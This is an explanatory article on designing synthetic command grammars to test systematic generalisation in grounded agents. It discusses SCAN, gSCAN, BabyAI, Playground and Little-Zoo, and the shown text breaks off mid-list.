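# Synthetic Command Grammars for Grounded Agents: Designing Verbs, Colours and Object Categories to Test Generalisation

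## What a synthetic command grammar is and why researchers use one

A synthetic command grammar is a finite set of words and combination rules, written by a researcher, that generates every instruction an artificial agent can receive. For example, a grammar with three verbs, four colours and ten object names, in which each command consists of a verb, a colour and an object, produces 120 commands, such as "grasp red cat", and the researcher can list them all. Machine-learning researchers use these grammars to test whether an agent that has learned some of the commands can carry out others it has never encountered.

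The agents are grounded, which means that they must carry out instructions by acting in a world they perceive, real or simulated. For "grasp red cat", the program that runs the experiment might place a red cat, a blue cat and a red lamp at random positions in a flat simulated room. The agent receives the three words, together with a picture of the room or a list of what is in it, and then moves about. At the end the program runs a success check, a few lines of code that test whether the state of the room satisfies the command. Here the agent succeeds if it is holding the red cat, whatever route it took.

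The red cat is the referent of the command, the object that the phrase "red cat" picks out. The blue cat and the red lamp are distractors, objects that an agent could mistake for the referent. Without them, an agent could pass the test by ignoring the words and grabbing the only object in the room. Researchers call the verb the predicate and define it by the change in the world that counts as fulfilling it. An attribute is a property, such as colour or size, that can vary without changing what kind of object something is. The object type is the most specific kind of object that the grammar names, such as "cat" or "lamp", while an object category covers several types, such as "animal" or "living thing". The command "Grow any plant", from the simulated environment Playground (2020), uses a category word, so the agent has to work out which things in the room are plants.

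### New combinations of old words

Researchers test whether such an agent can do something that people do with language all the time. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, an attack on neural networks as models of the mind, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) called linguistic ability systematic, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences goes together with the ability to understand certain others. They pointed out that no native speaker of English knows how to say that John loves the girl without also knowing how to say that the girl loves John. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) write the same point as a pattern in which anyone who can understand aRb can also understand bRa, where a and b are things and R is a relation between them.

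Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted this with learning a language by memorising an enormous phrase book. A tourist with a phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. They added that learning single words really is like memorising a phrase book, since learning "cat" teaches nothing about "deciduous conifer". This matters for test design because an agent's failure on a word it has never met is not a failure of systematicity. They also applied the idea to animals, and thought it would be very odd to find one that could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could not learn to choose the picture in which the triangle is larger.

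From this they concluded that thoughts, like sentences, have parts, and that the mind is therefore not a connectionist network. A command grammar cannot settle that question because, as Vegner and colleagues stress, the 1988 argument concerned systematic representations inside the mind, and a benchmark measures only systematic behaviour.

Two terms from machine learning need keeping apart here. Out-of-distribution generalisation is success on test cases that the process generating the training data could not have produced. It covers a darker room, a colour word the agent has never heard, or a command twice as long as any in training. Systematic generalisation is narrower: success on new combinations of words that the agent learned, one by one, in other combinations. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, state the condition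 in sets. Let P be the basic units (words with their meanings), R the rules for combining them, and C the combinations that result. A proper test then requires

- C_train ∩ C_test = ∅, so that no combination occurs in both training and test;
- P_test ⊆ P_train and R_test ⊆ R_train, so that every unit and every rule in the test has also occurred in training.

An agent that has practised "grasp red cat" and "grasp blue lamp" can be fairly tested on "grasp blue cat", which combines familiar words in a new way. "Grasp violet cat" would not be a fair test, because the agent has not practised the word "violet".

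### Why natural data cannot isolate one kind of novelty

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, note that the overwhelming majority of sentences occur only once, even in a large corpus, so any translation program that works at all must be generalising. Finding out how it generalises is difficult.

Suppose engineers train a household robot on recorded requests from real homes, then test it on a new one: "put the turquoise gravy boat behind the toaster that Anna left on the stairs". The robot fails. It may not know the word "gravy boat", or it may never have met "turquoise" used with crockery. A toaster on the stairs is also an odd scene, and the sentence is longer than most. Any of these four differences could explain the failure, and the recordings are unlikely to include another request that differs from ordinary ones in only one way. An extra difference that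 could equally explain a result is called a confound. Confounds are common in natural data because rare things tend to occur together, as when unusual words appear in long sentences about unusual situations.

Collecting more data helps only so much, because even very large datasets miss most combinations of words. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, marked which adjectives occur with which nouns in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images, and most cells of the resulting grid are empty. Some missing pairs, such as "electric cheese", matter little, but plausible ones such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" are also rare or absent. Two thousand adjectives and ten thousand nouns make twenty million pairs, and adding fifty verbs makes a billion triples, while people writing captions mostly repeat the same common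 combinations.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 captioned pictures of tomatoes, 990 of them red, and hardly any other red things. A model trained on it learns to find "the red tomato". It may have learned "red" as a colour, which it could also find on a cup or a car, or it may have learned "red" as the general look of a tomato. A model of either kind would behave identically on the 990 pictures. The other ten show green tomatoes, but they are a poor test because green tomatoes usually hang on a vine, outdoors, with the word "unripe" in the caption. If the model gets them wrong, the colour, the setting or the wording could be the reason.

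A researcher can distinguish the two models with a grammar of three colours and three objects. They write nine commands of the form "grasp red tomato", train the agent equally often on eight of them, and withhold the ninth.

| | tomato | cup | ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | training | withheld | training |
| **green** | training | training | training |
| **blue** | training | training | training |

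The test command is "grasp red cup", in a room with a red cup, a red tomato and a blue cup. An agent for which "red" means "like a tomato" takes the tomato. An agent that attends only to the noun takes one of the two cups at random and succeeds about half the time. An agent that has learned both words, and how a colour word and a noun combine, takes the red cup every time. Only the pairing of "red" with "cup" is new. As in training, the command has three words and the room has three objects, and the agent has practised with red things and with cups. If it can still "grasp green cup" in a similar room but cannot "grasp red cup", the new pairing is the only remaining explanation.

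A small difference in practice still remains, because in this grid the agent has met "red" and "cup" in two commands each and "green" in three. Withholding one cell from every row and every column removes this difference by leaving each word in exactly two training commands. Uselis and colleagues used this balanced design with pictures instead of commands. They trained a standard image-recognition network, ResNet-50, to name two properties of each picture, such as its colour and its shape, with three values per property and each value seen in two combinations. Accuracy was close to 100% on the seen combinations and fell sharply on the unseen ones. For the digits in a set of coloured handwritten numerals, the drop was about 78%. In every dataset, though, accuracy on at least one property fell by only 3% to 17%. The design made it possible to identify which properties the network was failing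 on.

They also trained the network on data like the tomato corpus, in which each value of one property appeared with only one value of the other. Even with four times as many pictures of the same pairs, accuracy on unseen pairs was 60% to 80% below accuracy on seen ones.

### SCAN

Most current work of this kind descends from SCAN, a dataset that Lake and Baroni posted in 2017 and presented at a conference the following year. It contains written commands, each paired with its only correct sequence of actions. "Jump" corresponds to JUMP, "jump left" to LTURN JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" to LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. "Around" means doing the action after each quarter of a full turn, so "jump around right" is RTURN JUMP repeated four times. The commands use 13 words and the outputs use 6 actions. Because no rule can apply to its own result, the grammar can produce only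 20,910 commands.

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks in 180 configurations, running each five times. These networks read a command one word at a time and then write out actions one at a time. As a control, Lake and Baroni split the commands at random, training the networks on 80% and testing them on the other 20%. The best configuration got 99.8% right. With only 4% of the commands for training, accuracy still reached about 93%. The high accuracy is less impressive given that nearly all the parts of the test commands were familiar. Even with 2% of the commands for training, every test command without "and" or "after" had already appeared in the training set, alone or inside a longer command, eight times on average.

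In the "jump" split, the networks practised "jump" on its own, as a one-word command that made up a tenth of all training presentations, along with every command about walking, running and looking. They were then tested on the longer commands with "jump" in them, such as "jump twice", which had been left out of training. The best configuration scored 1.2%. The network that had done best across all the experiments scored 0.08%, and in a typical run it got only two of the longer commands right, both beginning with "jump and". In a parallel test with "turn left" in place of "jump", the best score was 90.3%.

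The difference arises because a network that has practised "walk left" has already written LTURN as part of a longer string, whereas it has written JUMP only alone. Lake and Baroni compared the network's internal vectors for different commands, on a scale where 1 means pointing in the same direction. "Run" lay close to "look", at 0.73, but the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at 0.15. Nothing in training had shown the network that jumping is the same sort of thing as running. When the researchers let it practise 8 of the longer "jump" commands, it scored 38.3% on the rest, and with 32 of them it scored 88.4%. This learning is gradual, whereas someone who had grasped a rule would need no such examples.

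In a third test, the networks were trained on commands that need up to 22 actions and then tested on commands that need 24 to 48. The best score was 20.8%.

Vegner and colleagues classify these splits by the kind of generalisation they require, using a scale that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. Weak systematicity is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar words when each word has already appeared in the same position in a sentence. Quasi-systematicity extends this ability to embedded clauses, and strong systematicity extends it to words in positions where they have never appeared. Vegner and colleagues suspect that the random split tests only weak systematicity, think the length split requires at least quasi-systematicity, and interpret the "jump" split as an attempt to test strong systematicity.

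Bastings and colleagues, in *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation, and simple modelling tricks raised the scores. Loula and colleagues, in *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), addressed the problem of the isolated verb by building splits from words that were all well practised. For example, the networks had already seen "jump", "around" and "right", but not the phrase "jump around right". They still failed to learn the composition rules.

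A more basic objection is that there is no reason to expect a learner to do well on data unlike its training data. Lake and Baroni grant that their results could be seen as trivially confirming this, but they answer that how unlike the data are depends on how the learner describes them. A learner with the rule that "x twice" means doing x and then x again can substitute any action for x, so "jump twice" is hardly different from "walk twice". People seem to learn that way, but the training commands never strictly imply the rule. Likewise, in the tomato grid, "red means red, except on cups" fits all eight training commands. So a held-out test measures which of the rules that fit the training data a learner prefers.

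The 2017 scores come from small networks trained only on SCAN. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, show the same pattern when researchers train them from scratch in the same way, as Noviello, Beger and colleagues (2025) found in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization*. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) reports a score of zero on the "jump" split for two-layer Transformers under all four training schedules in the experiment. Fu and Liu started from language models already trained on a large part of the internet, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and trained them further on SCAN commands. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a dash where the researchers did not report a split.

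| Model | Random | "Jump" | "Turn left" | Longer outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best recurrent network on each split (Lake and Baroni) | 99.8 | 1.2 | 90.3 | 20.8 |
| Transformer trained on SCAN alone (Noviello and colleagues) | 99.9 | 0.4 | – | 13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, further trained on SCAN (Fu and Liu) | – | – | 69.0 | 11.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, further trained on SCAN (Fu and Liu) | – | – | 78.1 | 18.4 |

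Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its complete answer is correct, raised the two language models' scores slightly, to at most 79.1% on "turn left" and 23.4% on longer outputs.

High scores on the hard splits are possible with other methods. Noviello and colleagues gave a small Transformer an explicit library of the grammar's rules and had it take commands apart one layer at a time. This system exceeded 99% on every split, but it depends heavily on the library, and accuracy on the whole task fell below 0.1% when they slightly corrupted the rules. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, changed only the data. When they added up to 90 invented verbs that behave like "walk", scores on the withheld "jump" commands rose from almost nothing to between 60% and 90%. Much of the failure on the original split therefore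 comes from having only four such verbs in the vocabulary, and less comes from the network than many readers of the 2017 paper supposed.

Language models can also attempt SCAN with no further training. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) placed five to eight worked SCAN examples in the prompt and asked for the answer to a new command, repeating this 1,000 times. They tested 16 models on SCAN and eight similar tasks. Over all nine tasks combined, larger models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did better than small ones such as Llama-3.1-8B. Those models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the results don't show how well the best systems of late 2026 would do. Scores on SCAN are also hard to interpret. Zheng and colleagues warn that SCAN may have leaked into the models' training data, and a model trained on English text has already seen how "jump"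 is used, so the withheld cell may not be new to it.

### From strings to scenes

SCAN's main limitation for grounded agents is that its commands have no world attached. A model reads one string and writes another, so "jump left" always means LTURN JUMP. Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*, point out that this excludes language whose meaning depends on context. For example, "the small bottle" and "the large bottle" can refer to the same bottle, depending on which other bottles are around it. Their benchmark, grounded SCAN or gSCAN, also uses a fully listed command language, but pairs every command with a grid of coloured shapes in which the agent has to act. It also keeps a degree of control that natural data cannot offer. A random split first establishes that the agent can follow ordinary commands, and each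 command in the systematic tests then differs from the training set in only one respect.

The steps in building such a test for an agent that acts in a world have a natural order. The researcher first writes the words and the rules that combine them, then groups the object types into categories and decides which verbs should depend on them. The next step is to write the program that generates scenes and checks success. The researcher needs all of this before listing what the grammar can produce, choosing which combinations to withhold, and deciding how many the agent may see. The last step is scoring, which includes using the agent's mistakes to work out why it failed. An agent built on a pretrained model complicates nearly every step, because its training data already included most of the words.

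## Writing the vocabulary and the combination rules

A researcher writing a command grammar chooses the words, sorts them into slots such as "colour" and "object", and decides which objects each verb can take. These choices limit every later test, because the researcher can withhold from training only combinations that the grammar produces. Without colour words, for instance, the researcher cannot test whether an agent that has practised with red tomatoes and green cups understands "red cup".

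### The Playground grammar

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, built Playground to study an agent that chooses its own goals. The world is a flat square with three objects. The agent is a small disc that can move in any direction, grasp an object it touches, and let it go. It can make an animal grow by bringing it food or water, and a plant by bringing it water, but furniture never grows. The agent receives numbers rather than images, because Colas and colleagues wanted to keep problems of vision out of the experiment. The numbers give each object's type, position, colour and size, and whether the agent is holding it.

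Nobody gives this agent orders. It picks a sentence as its goal, and the program places the objects it needs in the scene. At the end of the episode a simulated partner, a fixed routine that plays the part of a parent, describes what the agent has achieved, for example "you grasp red door". The agent removes "you" and can choose "grasp red door" as a goal from then on. The same sentences therefore serve as descriptions and as commands, and the grammar covers only sentences that can come true in this world. It has four patterns:

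- "go" and a zone of the square, as in "go bottom left";
- "grasp", then a colour or "any", then an object type or a category word, as in "grasp red cat" or "grasp any animal";
- "grow" in the same pattern, but only with animals, plants and the category words "living_thing", "animal" and "plant";
- "grasp" or "grow" with "any", a colour and "thing", as in "grasp any blue thing".

| Slot | Words |
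|---|---|
| Zone | bottom, bottom left, bottom right, center, left, right, top, top left, top right |
| Colour | blue, green, red |
| Furniture | carpet, chair, cupboard, desk, door, lamp, sink, sofa, table, window |
| Plant | algae, bonsai, bush, cactus, carnivorous, flower, grass, rose, tea, tree |
| Animal | cat, chameleon, cow, dog, fly, human, lion, mouse, parrot, pig |
| Supply | food, water |
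| Category | animal, furniture, living_thing, plant, supply |

Ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture and two supplies make 32 object types. Since "any" can stand in place of a colour, the colour slot has four fillers. The number of commands is then:

- go: 9
- grasp: 4 × (32 + 5) + 3 = 151
- grow: 4 × (20 + 3) + 3 = 95
- total: 255

Colas and colleagues state that there are 256 commands, one more than their printed rules produce. Karch, Colas and colleagues (2020) repeat the figure and the rules in *Deep Sets for Generalization in RL*, a companion paper about the agent's network. A command such as "grasp any thing" would make up the difference, but the rules do not produce it. A second small mismatch is easier to explain. Colas and colleagues write that one of their tests withholds 48 "grow" commands about plants, but their list names 44, because the four commands with "flower"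 already belong to another test. Neither mistake affects the findings. Using a program to generate and count the commands would have revealed both, and a researcher can publish the resulting list with the grammar.

The number of commands a new word adds depends on its category. With *c* colours, the Playground grammar has 69 + 62*c* commands, so a fourth colour would add 62. A new animal would add eight and a new piece of furniture four. An agent that practises all commands equally often therefore gets more practice with some words than others, because "red" appears in 62 commands, "cat" in eight, "lamp" in four and "bottom left" in one.

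### The grammars of gSCAN and BabyAI

In gSCAN, an agent is given commands to carry out on a grid of coloured shapes. Ruis and colleagues write the grammar as rewriting rules, which replace symbols with words or further symbols until only words remain. A command starts as a verb phrase. One rule adds an adverb, another splits the verb phrase into "push" and an object phrase, and others turn the object phrase into an article, some adjectives and a shape. These rules can produce "push a small red circle cautiously". The verbs are "walk to", "push" and "pull", and the adverbs are "cautiously", "hesitantly", "while spinning" and "while zigzagging".

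Two of the printed rules are recursive, so taken literally the grammar also produces "walk to a red red small circle" and sets no limit on command length. The commands in the dataset are simpler. If a command has at most one size word, one colour word and one adverb, there are 3 × 5 × 3 = 45 object phrases (no size, "big" or "small"; no colour or one of four; one of three shapes). Three verbs make 135 commands without adverbs, and the option of an adverb raises this to 675. The smaller number matches the statistics Ruis and colleagues report for their test on long action sequences, where 80,865 distinct training examples and an average of 599 situations per command give 135 commands. The printed rules also omit "yellow", although one of the benchmark's tests is about yellow squares, and they use "a" where the examples mostly use "the". The released code is therefore a better basis for rebuilding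 the benchmark.

BabyAI, a platform for research on grounded language learning, dates from 2018. Its agent moves through a grid of rooms with doors, keys, balls and boxes. The commands are written in the Baby Language, a small artificial subset of English. A typical command is "put the red ball next to the box on your left". The platform is still in use. In November 2026, Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues described 170 datasets of BabyAI episodes, covering every level, in *Minari*, a library of recorded data for training agents.

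An object description in the Baby Language consists of an article ("a" or "the"), an optional colour out of six, one of the four kinds of object and an optional position relative to the agent, such as "behind you". This gives 2 × 7 × 5 = 70 descriptions for each kind of object and 280 in all. The verbs take different objects:

- "go to" takes any description: 280 commands
- "pick up" takes anything but a door: 210
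- "open" takes only doors: 70
- "put ... next to ..." takes two descriptions, the first of which cannot be a door: 210 × 280 = 58,800

The grammar produces 59,360 simple commands. Joining two of them with "and" brings the number to about 3.5 billion, and joining two of the results with "then" or "after you" brings it to about 2.5 × 10¹⁹.

| | Playground | gSCAN | Baby Language |
|---|---|---|---|
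| Verbs | go, grasp, grow | walk to, push, pull | go to, pick up, open, put next to |
| Colours | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Object words | 32 types, 5 categories, "thing" | 3 shapes | 4 kinds |
| Size words | none | big, small | none |
| Place words | 9 zones | none | 4 positions relative to the agent |
| Adverbs | none | 4 | none |
| Joining words | none | none | and, then, after you |
| Commands | 255 | 675 | about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ |

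### What each choice makes possible and what it costs

With a fixed amount of training data, a larger language leaves less practice for each command. *DAIL* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a toy grid where each instruction was an arbitrary number standing for one of ten destinations. The agent learned from 1,024 recorded random journeys. With fewer than 16 instructions, it usually reached the right place. As the number of instructions rose towards 512, which left two journeys for each, success fell steeply, and doubling the size of the network did not prevent this. The numbers share no parts, so learning one instruction does not help with another. In a grammar, practice with "grasp red cat" can teach the agent something about "grasp red lamp". The toy grid is therefore a worst case, though an agent that learns each command separately would be in much the same position.

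Verbs take more work to add than other words. With at least two, a researcher can teach an object through one verb and test it with another, for example by having the agent grow flies and then asking it to grasp one. With only three or four verbs, an agent has little evidence that verbs form a class. Moisio and colleagues reduced this weakness in SCAN by adding dozens of invented verbs, each of which needed only a new output symbol. In a simulated world, someone has to program what each verb does to each object and how to recognise success, which probably explains why all three grammars have so few.

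A verb with two objects enlarges the language much faster than a verb with one. "Put next to" accounts for 99% of the simple commands in the Baby Language, so a program that picks commands at random would rarely produce one to open a door. The program should pick the verb first and then fill the slots. "Put next to" commands are also harder to carry out. Xie and colleagues trained six methods on one BabyAI level with about 6,000 tasks, withholding roughly 40% of them. All six did worst on the withheld "put next to" tasks, where the best method succeeded 49% of the time, against 99% for "open".

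Karch and colleagues had a similar problem when they added relations between objects to Playground. The command "grasp any right_of dog thing" asks for an object that was to the right of a dog at the start. Four such position words, each combined with 40 possible colours, types and categories, make 160 new commands. The part of the original agent that judges success processed one object at a time and so could not represent a relation between two. They had to rebuild it to process every pair.

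Colour words are easier to add, provided that colour can vary freely. In Playground any object can be red, blue or green, including water and humans, and the exact shade varies within a range for each word. Because colour and type are independent, a researcher can withhold "red tree" from training and still include other red things and other trees. If every plant were green, colour and type would be confounded, as with the red tomatoes. Free colours also produce odd objects, such as blue lions. An agent trained from scratch has no prior expectations about the colour of lions, but one pretrained on a lot of text might.

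Size words can be absolute or relative. An absolute size word always refers to the same measurement, so it behaves like another colour and allows the same tests. In gSCAN, "big" and "small" are relative. A circle of size 2 is "the small circle" beside one of size 4 and "the big circle" beside one of size 1. This let Ruis and colleagues withhold every command that calls a size-2 circle small, and then test whether the agent could still pick it out among larger ones.

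Relative words need something to compare with, so every gSCAN scene for "the small red circle" also contains a larger red circle. An agent that ignores "small" still picks the right circle half the time, so a researcher has to judge its score against 50% rather than zero. gSCAN has four sizes. An object of size 1 can never be the big one and an object of size 4 can never be the small one, so only the two middle sizes can show whether an agent treats the words as relative. Playground has no size words, although its objects differ in size. Size words would have been awkward there because "grow" changes an object's size in the middle of the task.

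The choice between "the" and "any" decides how many objects count as correct. Playground accepts any object that fits, so "grasp any cat" allows a cat of any colour, and with two red cats in the room either one fulfils "grasp red cat". Commands with "any" can test whether an agent ignores colour when the command does not mention it. They also make lucky success more likely, since in a scene of three animals every choice fulfils "grasp any animal". In gSCAN exactly one object fits each command, so a wrong choice can always be detected, but the program has to check that every scene contains only one match. The Baby Language uses both "the" and "a", as in "put the yellow key next to a green ball".

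Joining words such as "after" make it possible to test whether an agent follows the order of events or the order of words. "Open the red door after you pick up a key" mentions the door first, but the agent has to fetch the key first. Joining words also make it easy to build test commands longer than any in training. But the researcher can no longer list all the commands. Each of the datasets that Younis and colleagues describe contains 1,000 episodes, a tiny sample of the 2.5 × 10¹⁹ commands in the full language. To withhold commands from training, the researcher has to state a pattern, such as "yellow box", and have the program reject any training command that matches it. Failures are also harder to interpret, because an agent that fails a four-part command may have misunderstood any of the parts or their order.

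Adverbs change how the agent acts without changing the outcome. In gSCAN, an agent told to act "cautiously" looks both ways before each step, and one told to act "hesitantly" pauses after each step. "While spinning" adds a full turn for every cell, and "while zigzagging" makes the agent alternate between horizontal and vertical moves on a diagonal route. A researcher can leave commands that combine "pull" with "while spinning" out of training, then test whether the agent can follow them.

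Adverbs make the success check stricter. "Walk to the circle" and "walk to the circle cautiously" end in the same state, so the program has to inspect the whole sequence of actions. Adverbs can also lengthen that sequence. Looking both ways before each step takes four turns, which increases a walk of five cells from 5 actions to 25. Ruis and colleagues found that accuracy on the adverb tests fell as the required sequence became longer, so a failure on a new adverb may partly reflect length. The agent can also ignore "while zigzagging" and still be right when the target lies straight ahead.

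### Commands that are grammatical but impossible

Playground's rules restrict "grow" to living things. If "grow" accepted the same objects as "grasp", the grammar would produce 56 more commands, among them "grow red lamp" and "grow any water". Colas and colleagues classify these as valid sentences that nobody can achieve in Playground. A researcher can drop such commands or keep them, with or without a separate label.

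Dropping impossible commands makes some words redundant. In Playground, the ten furniture words, the two supplies and the categories "furniture" and "supply" then occur only with "grasp". When a command contains "lamp", the agent can work out the verb from the noun, so these commands don't test whether it understands "grasp". Keeping the impossible commands removes this shortcut, but the agent then spends training time on goals that never bring a reward. It also lowers the highest possible score to 82%, because only 255 of the 311 commands in the enlarged grammar are achievable.

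Playground needs a separate label because its agent invents goals. The agent looks for two known sentences that differ in one word and treats the differing words as interchangeable. From "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" it concludes that "grasp" and "grow" can replace each other, and from "grasp green tree" it then makes "grow green tree". By the same reasoning it makes "grow red lamp". Starting from the training goals, this method yields 136 new sentences:

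| Kind of sentence | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Achievable, withheld from training | grow green tree | 56 |
| Grammatical but impossible, with "grow" | grow red lamp | 56 |
| Grammatical but impossible, with "go" | go right top | 12 |
| Ungrammatical | grasp red blue thing | 12 |

Colas and colleagues use the achievable sentences to measure how good the agent's inventions are. The 56 achievable sentences make up 87.5% of the withheld goals. They report that 45% of the inventions are useful, which matches 56 out of 124, the number left after removing the ungrammatical ones. With those included, the share is 41%. The labels depend on the grammar writer as much as on the world. "Go right top" counts as impossible, although the agent can go to the top right corner, and a more generous writer might have accepted the phrase as another way of saying "go top right".

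The impossible sentences also help to measure exploration. An agent that carries water to a lamp achieves nothing, but Colas and colleagues regard this as sensible behaviour in an agent that has seen animals grow and does not yet know that lamps cannot. They therefore count such attempts separately. The score for achieved goals alone would not distinguish a curious agent from one that wanders at random.

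In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) went further by including impossible goals in the test. Their environment, Little-Zoo, is a text version of Playground for agents built on language models. The agent chooses its goals by learning progress, which is how much its success rate on a goal has been changing. The success rate on an impossible goal never changes, so an agent that estimates progress well should soon stop choosing it. Gaven and colleagues put the impossible goals in a separate group for the comparison methods that rely on expert-defined groups of goals.

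According to flowersteam's *LittleZoo* project page, an agent has up to ten steps to attempt an impossible goal such as "grow table". This is the same limit as for growing a herbivore and more than three times the limit for grasping something.

If a test measures only instruction-following, it is usually simplest to drop impossible commands and accept the redundant verbs. If the agent chooses or invents its own goals, impossible commands are worth keeping, but always with a label, so that they are not included in the average success rate unnoticed.

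### A checklist for the finished grammar

Before fixing the grammar, a researcher can have a program list the commands, or a large sample of them, and check three things.

- Every slot should fill independently of the others. Colour and object type do so in Playground, but verb and object do not, because "grow" accepts 23 of the 37 object and category words. In the Baby Language "open" accepts only doors, so an agent that hears "open the red" needs no further word.
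- Every word should occur in several patterns. In Playground "cat" follows both "grasp" and "grow", and it combines with three colours and with "any". The zone "bottom left" occurs in a single command, so withholding that command would remove the phrase from training altogether.
- No word that matters to the test should always accompany another. The program can find such pairs by listing, for each word, the words that appear in every command containing it. In Playground "thing" always comes with "any", and zone words always come with "go", so an agent could ignore "go" completely and still succeed. In gSCAN "to" always follows "walk", which is harmless because "to" adds nothing to the meaning, and otherwise its verbs, colours, sizes, shapes and adverbs all combine freely.

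## Building object categories and verbs that depend on them

When an agent in Playground picks up a red cat, several commands come true at once, because the object words form a hierarchy. The category "living_thing" covers two other categories, the animals and the plants, which make up 20 of the 32 types, and "thing" covers everything. Picking up the red cat therefore fulfils seven commands:

- "grasp red cat" and "grasp any cat"
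- "grasp red animal" and "grasp any animal"
- "grasp red living_thing" and "grasp any living_thing"
- "grasp any red thing"

Picking up a red lamp fulfils only five, because no word lies between "furniture" and "thing".

The higher layers allow tests that a flat list of nouns does not. An agent can practise growing animals and grasping plants, and the researcher can then ask it to "grow any plant". But broad words increase the number of lucky successes that "any" already allows. Suppose the room contains one object that fits the command and two others drawn uniformly at random from all 32 types. An agent that grabs one of the three at random fulfils "grasp any cat" about 35% of the time and "grasp any living_thing" 75% of the time.

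### Categories that exist only in language

The numbers that a Playground agent receives include each object's type, but Colas and colleagues left out its category. Nothing in the agent's input marks cats and cows as belonging together. If the input contained such a mark, "animal" would work like a colour word, and the agent could check one number. Without it, the agent has to infer the category from the sentences that follow each episode:

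1. The agent carries food to a red cow, and the cow grows.
2. The simulated partner outputs every training sentence that is now true: "grow red cow", "grow any cow", "grow red animal", "grow any animal" and "grow any red thing".
3. The agent stores the final scene as a success for those five sentences. It also stores the scene as a failure for every other sentence it already knows, such as "grow any lion".
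4. A network trains on these examples until it can judge whether a sentence is true of a scene. Its judgements then serve as the agent's rewards.

The failures in step 3 show which objects fall outside each category. For example, when the agent picks up a lamp and the partner's output does not include "grasp any plant", the agent has evidence that lamps are not plants.

The agent has to learn membership type by type, so "animal" is in effect a list of ten types. An eleventh animal would have no mark of its category, so the agent could not recognise it as an animal before seeing it grow or receiving a description of it. Playground can therefore test whether an agent applies a learned category to a new verb, but not whether it extends the category to a new member on sight.

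The choice of withheld commands also affects how the agent learns each category word. Colas and colleagues removed "grasp any animal" and its three coloured versions from training, along with every "grow" command containing "plant" or "living_thing". In the remaining commands, "animal" occurs only after "grow", while "plant" and "living_thing" occur only after "grasp". The agent therefore learns which objects are animals only by making them grow, and must use the same grouping to grasp one in the test.

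### The rules of "grow"

When the agent chooses a "grow" goal, the partner adds a supply to the room (food or water for an animal, water for a plant). The agent moves to the supply, grasps it and carries it to the target. The outcome depends on the target's category.

| Target | Agent brings food | Agent brings water |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | grows | grows |
| Plant | nothing happens | grows |
| Furniture or another supply | nothing happens | nothing happens |

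The agent observes growth as a change in one number, the object's size. It cannot tell from a single snapshot whether a rose has grown or was large to begin with, so it also receives the difference between the current numbers and those at the start of the episode.

Under these rules, an agent can know a word without knowing its consequences. It can learn what "plant" refers to by picking up plants, but it cannot infer from the meanings of "grow" and "plant" that plants grow with water but not with food. Told to "grow any plant", it may go straight to the rose, which shows that it understood the noun, and still bring food. "Grasp" could not produce this error, because every object responds to it in the same way. A researcher can tell the two kinds of ignorance apart by recording which object the agent approached and which supply it carried. Because the words alone do not show which supply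 a plant needs, Colas and colleagues expected an agent that had practised only on animals to succeed with plants at most half the time before any further training.

The table also shows a weakness in the design. Water grows everything that can grow, so an agent that always carries water fulfils every "grow" command without distinguishing animals from plants. Only its use of food shows whether it can distinguish them. A researcher could remove this shortcut by giving each category a supply that works only for that category, such as food for animals and water for plants. But then an agent that treated plants like animals would always fail, and its score on "grow any plant" would no longer distinguish a sensible guess from random movement.

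### Weight classes in gSCAN

The hidden classes in gSCAN depend on an object's size instead of its type. Ruis and colleagues made objects of sizes 1 and 2 light and objects of sizes 3 and 4 heavy. The agent outputs "push" once to move a light object one cell and twice to move a heavy one. Pulling works the same way. The command "push the square" means pushing until a wall or another object blocks the way. A square with four free cells in front of it therefore needs four push actions if its size is 2 and eight if its size is 3.

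The gSCAN grammar has no word for "heavy", and the size words do not indicate weight, because they are relative and the weight class is fixed. A square of size 2 is always light and one of size 3 is always heavy, whether it is described as "big" or "small". The agent therefore has to ignore the adjective when it works out how many times to push.

Ruis and colleagues describe the test of this rule as inferring classes of nouns. They removed every example of pushing a square of size 3, but kept 7,656 examples of pulling one and 32,738 examples of pushing circles and cylinders of the same size. The networks did almost as well on the withheld cases as on ordinary ones. This is weaker evidence of category learning than it sounds, because any shape can be light or heavy and the size is part of the input. A network can learn that size 3 means two pushes without learning that sizes 3 and 4 belong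 to the same class. In Playground, by contrast, the rule for "grow" covers ten unrelated types that the agent must group for itself.

### The food chain in Little-Zoo

Later text versions of Playground changed both the categories and the rules. *SAC-GLAM* (Gaven, Romac and colleagues, 2024) kept the original rules for food and water but dropped the category words. Its commands name coloured objects, and 98% of its 8,470 tasks require the agent to do two things in order, as in "grow green mouse then grow blue rose".

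Little-Zoo, which followed in 2025, gives each category a diet of its own. It has six pieces of furniture, six plants, six herbivores, six carnivores and water. Plants begin as seeds and animals as babies. Commands name single objects, as in "grow lion", and never mention a category, so the agent can discover the categories only through their effects:

- Water turns a seed into a grown plant.
- A grown plant turns a baby herbivore into a grown one.
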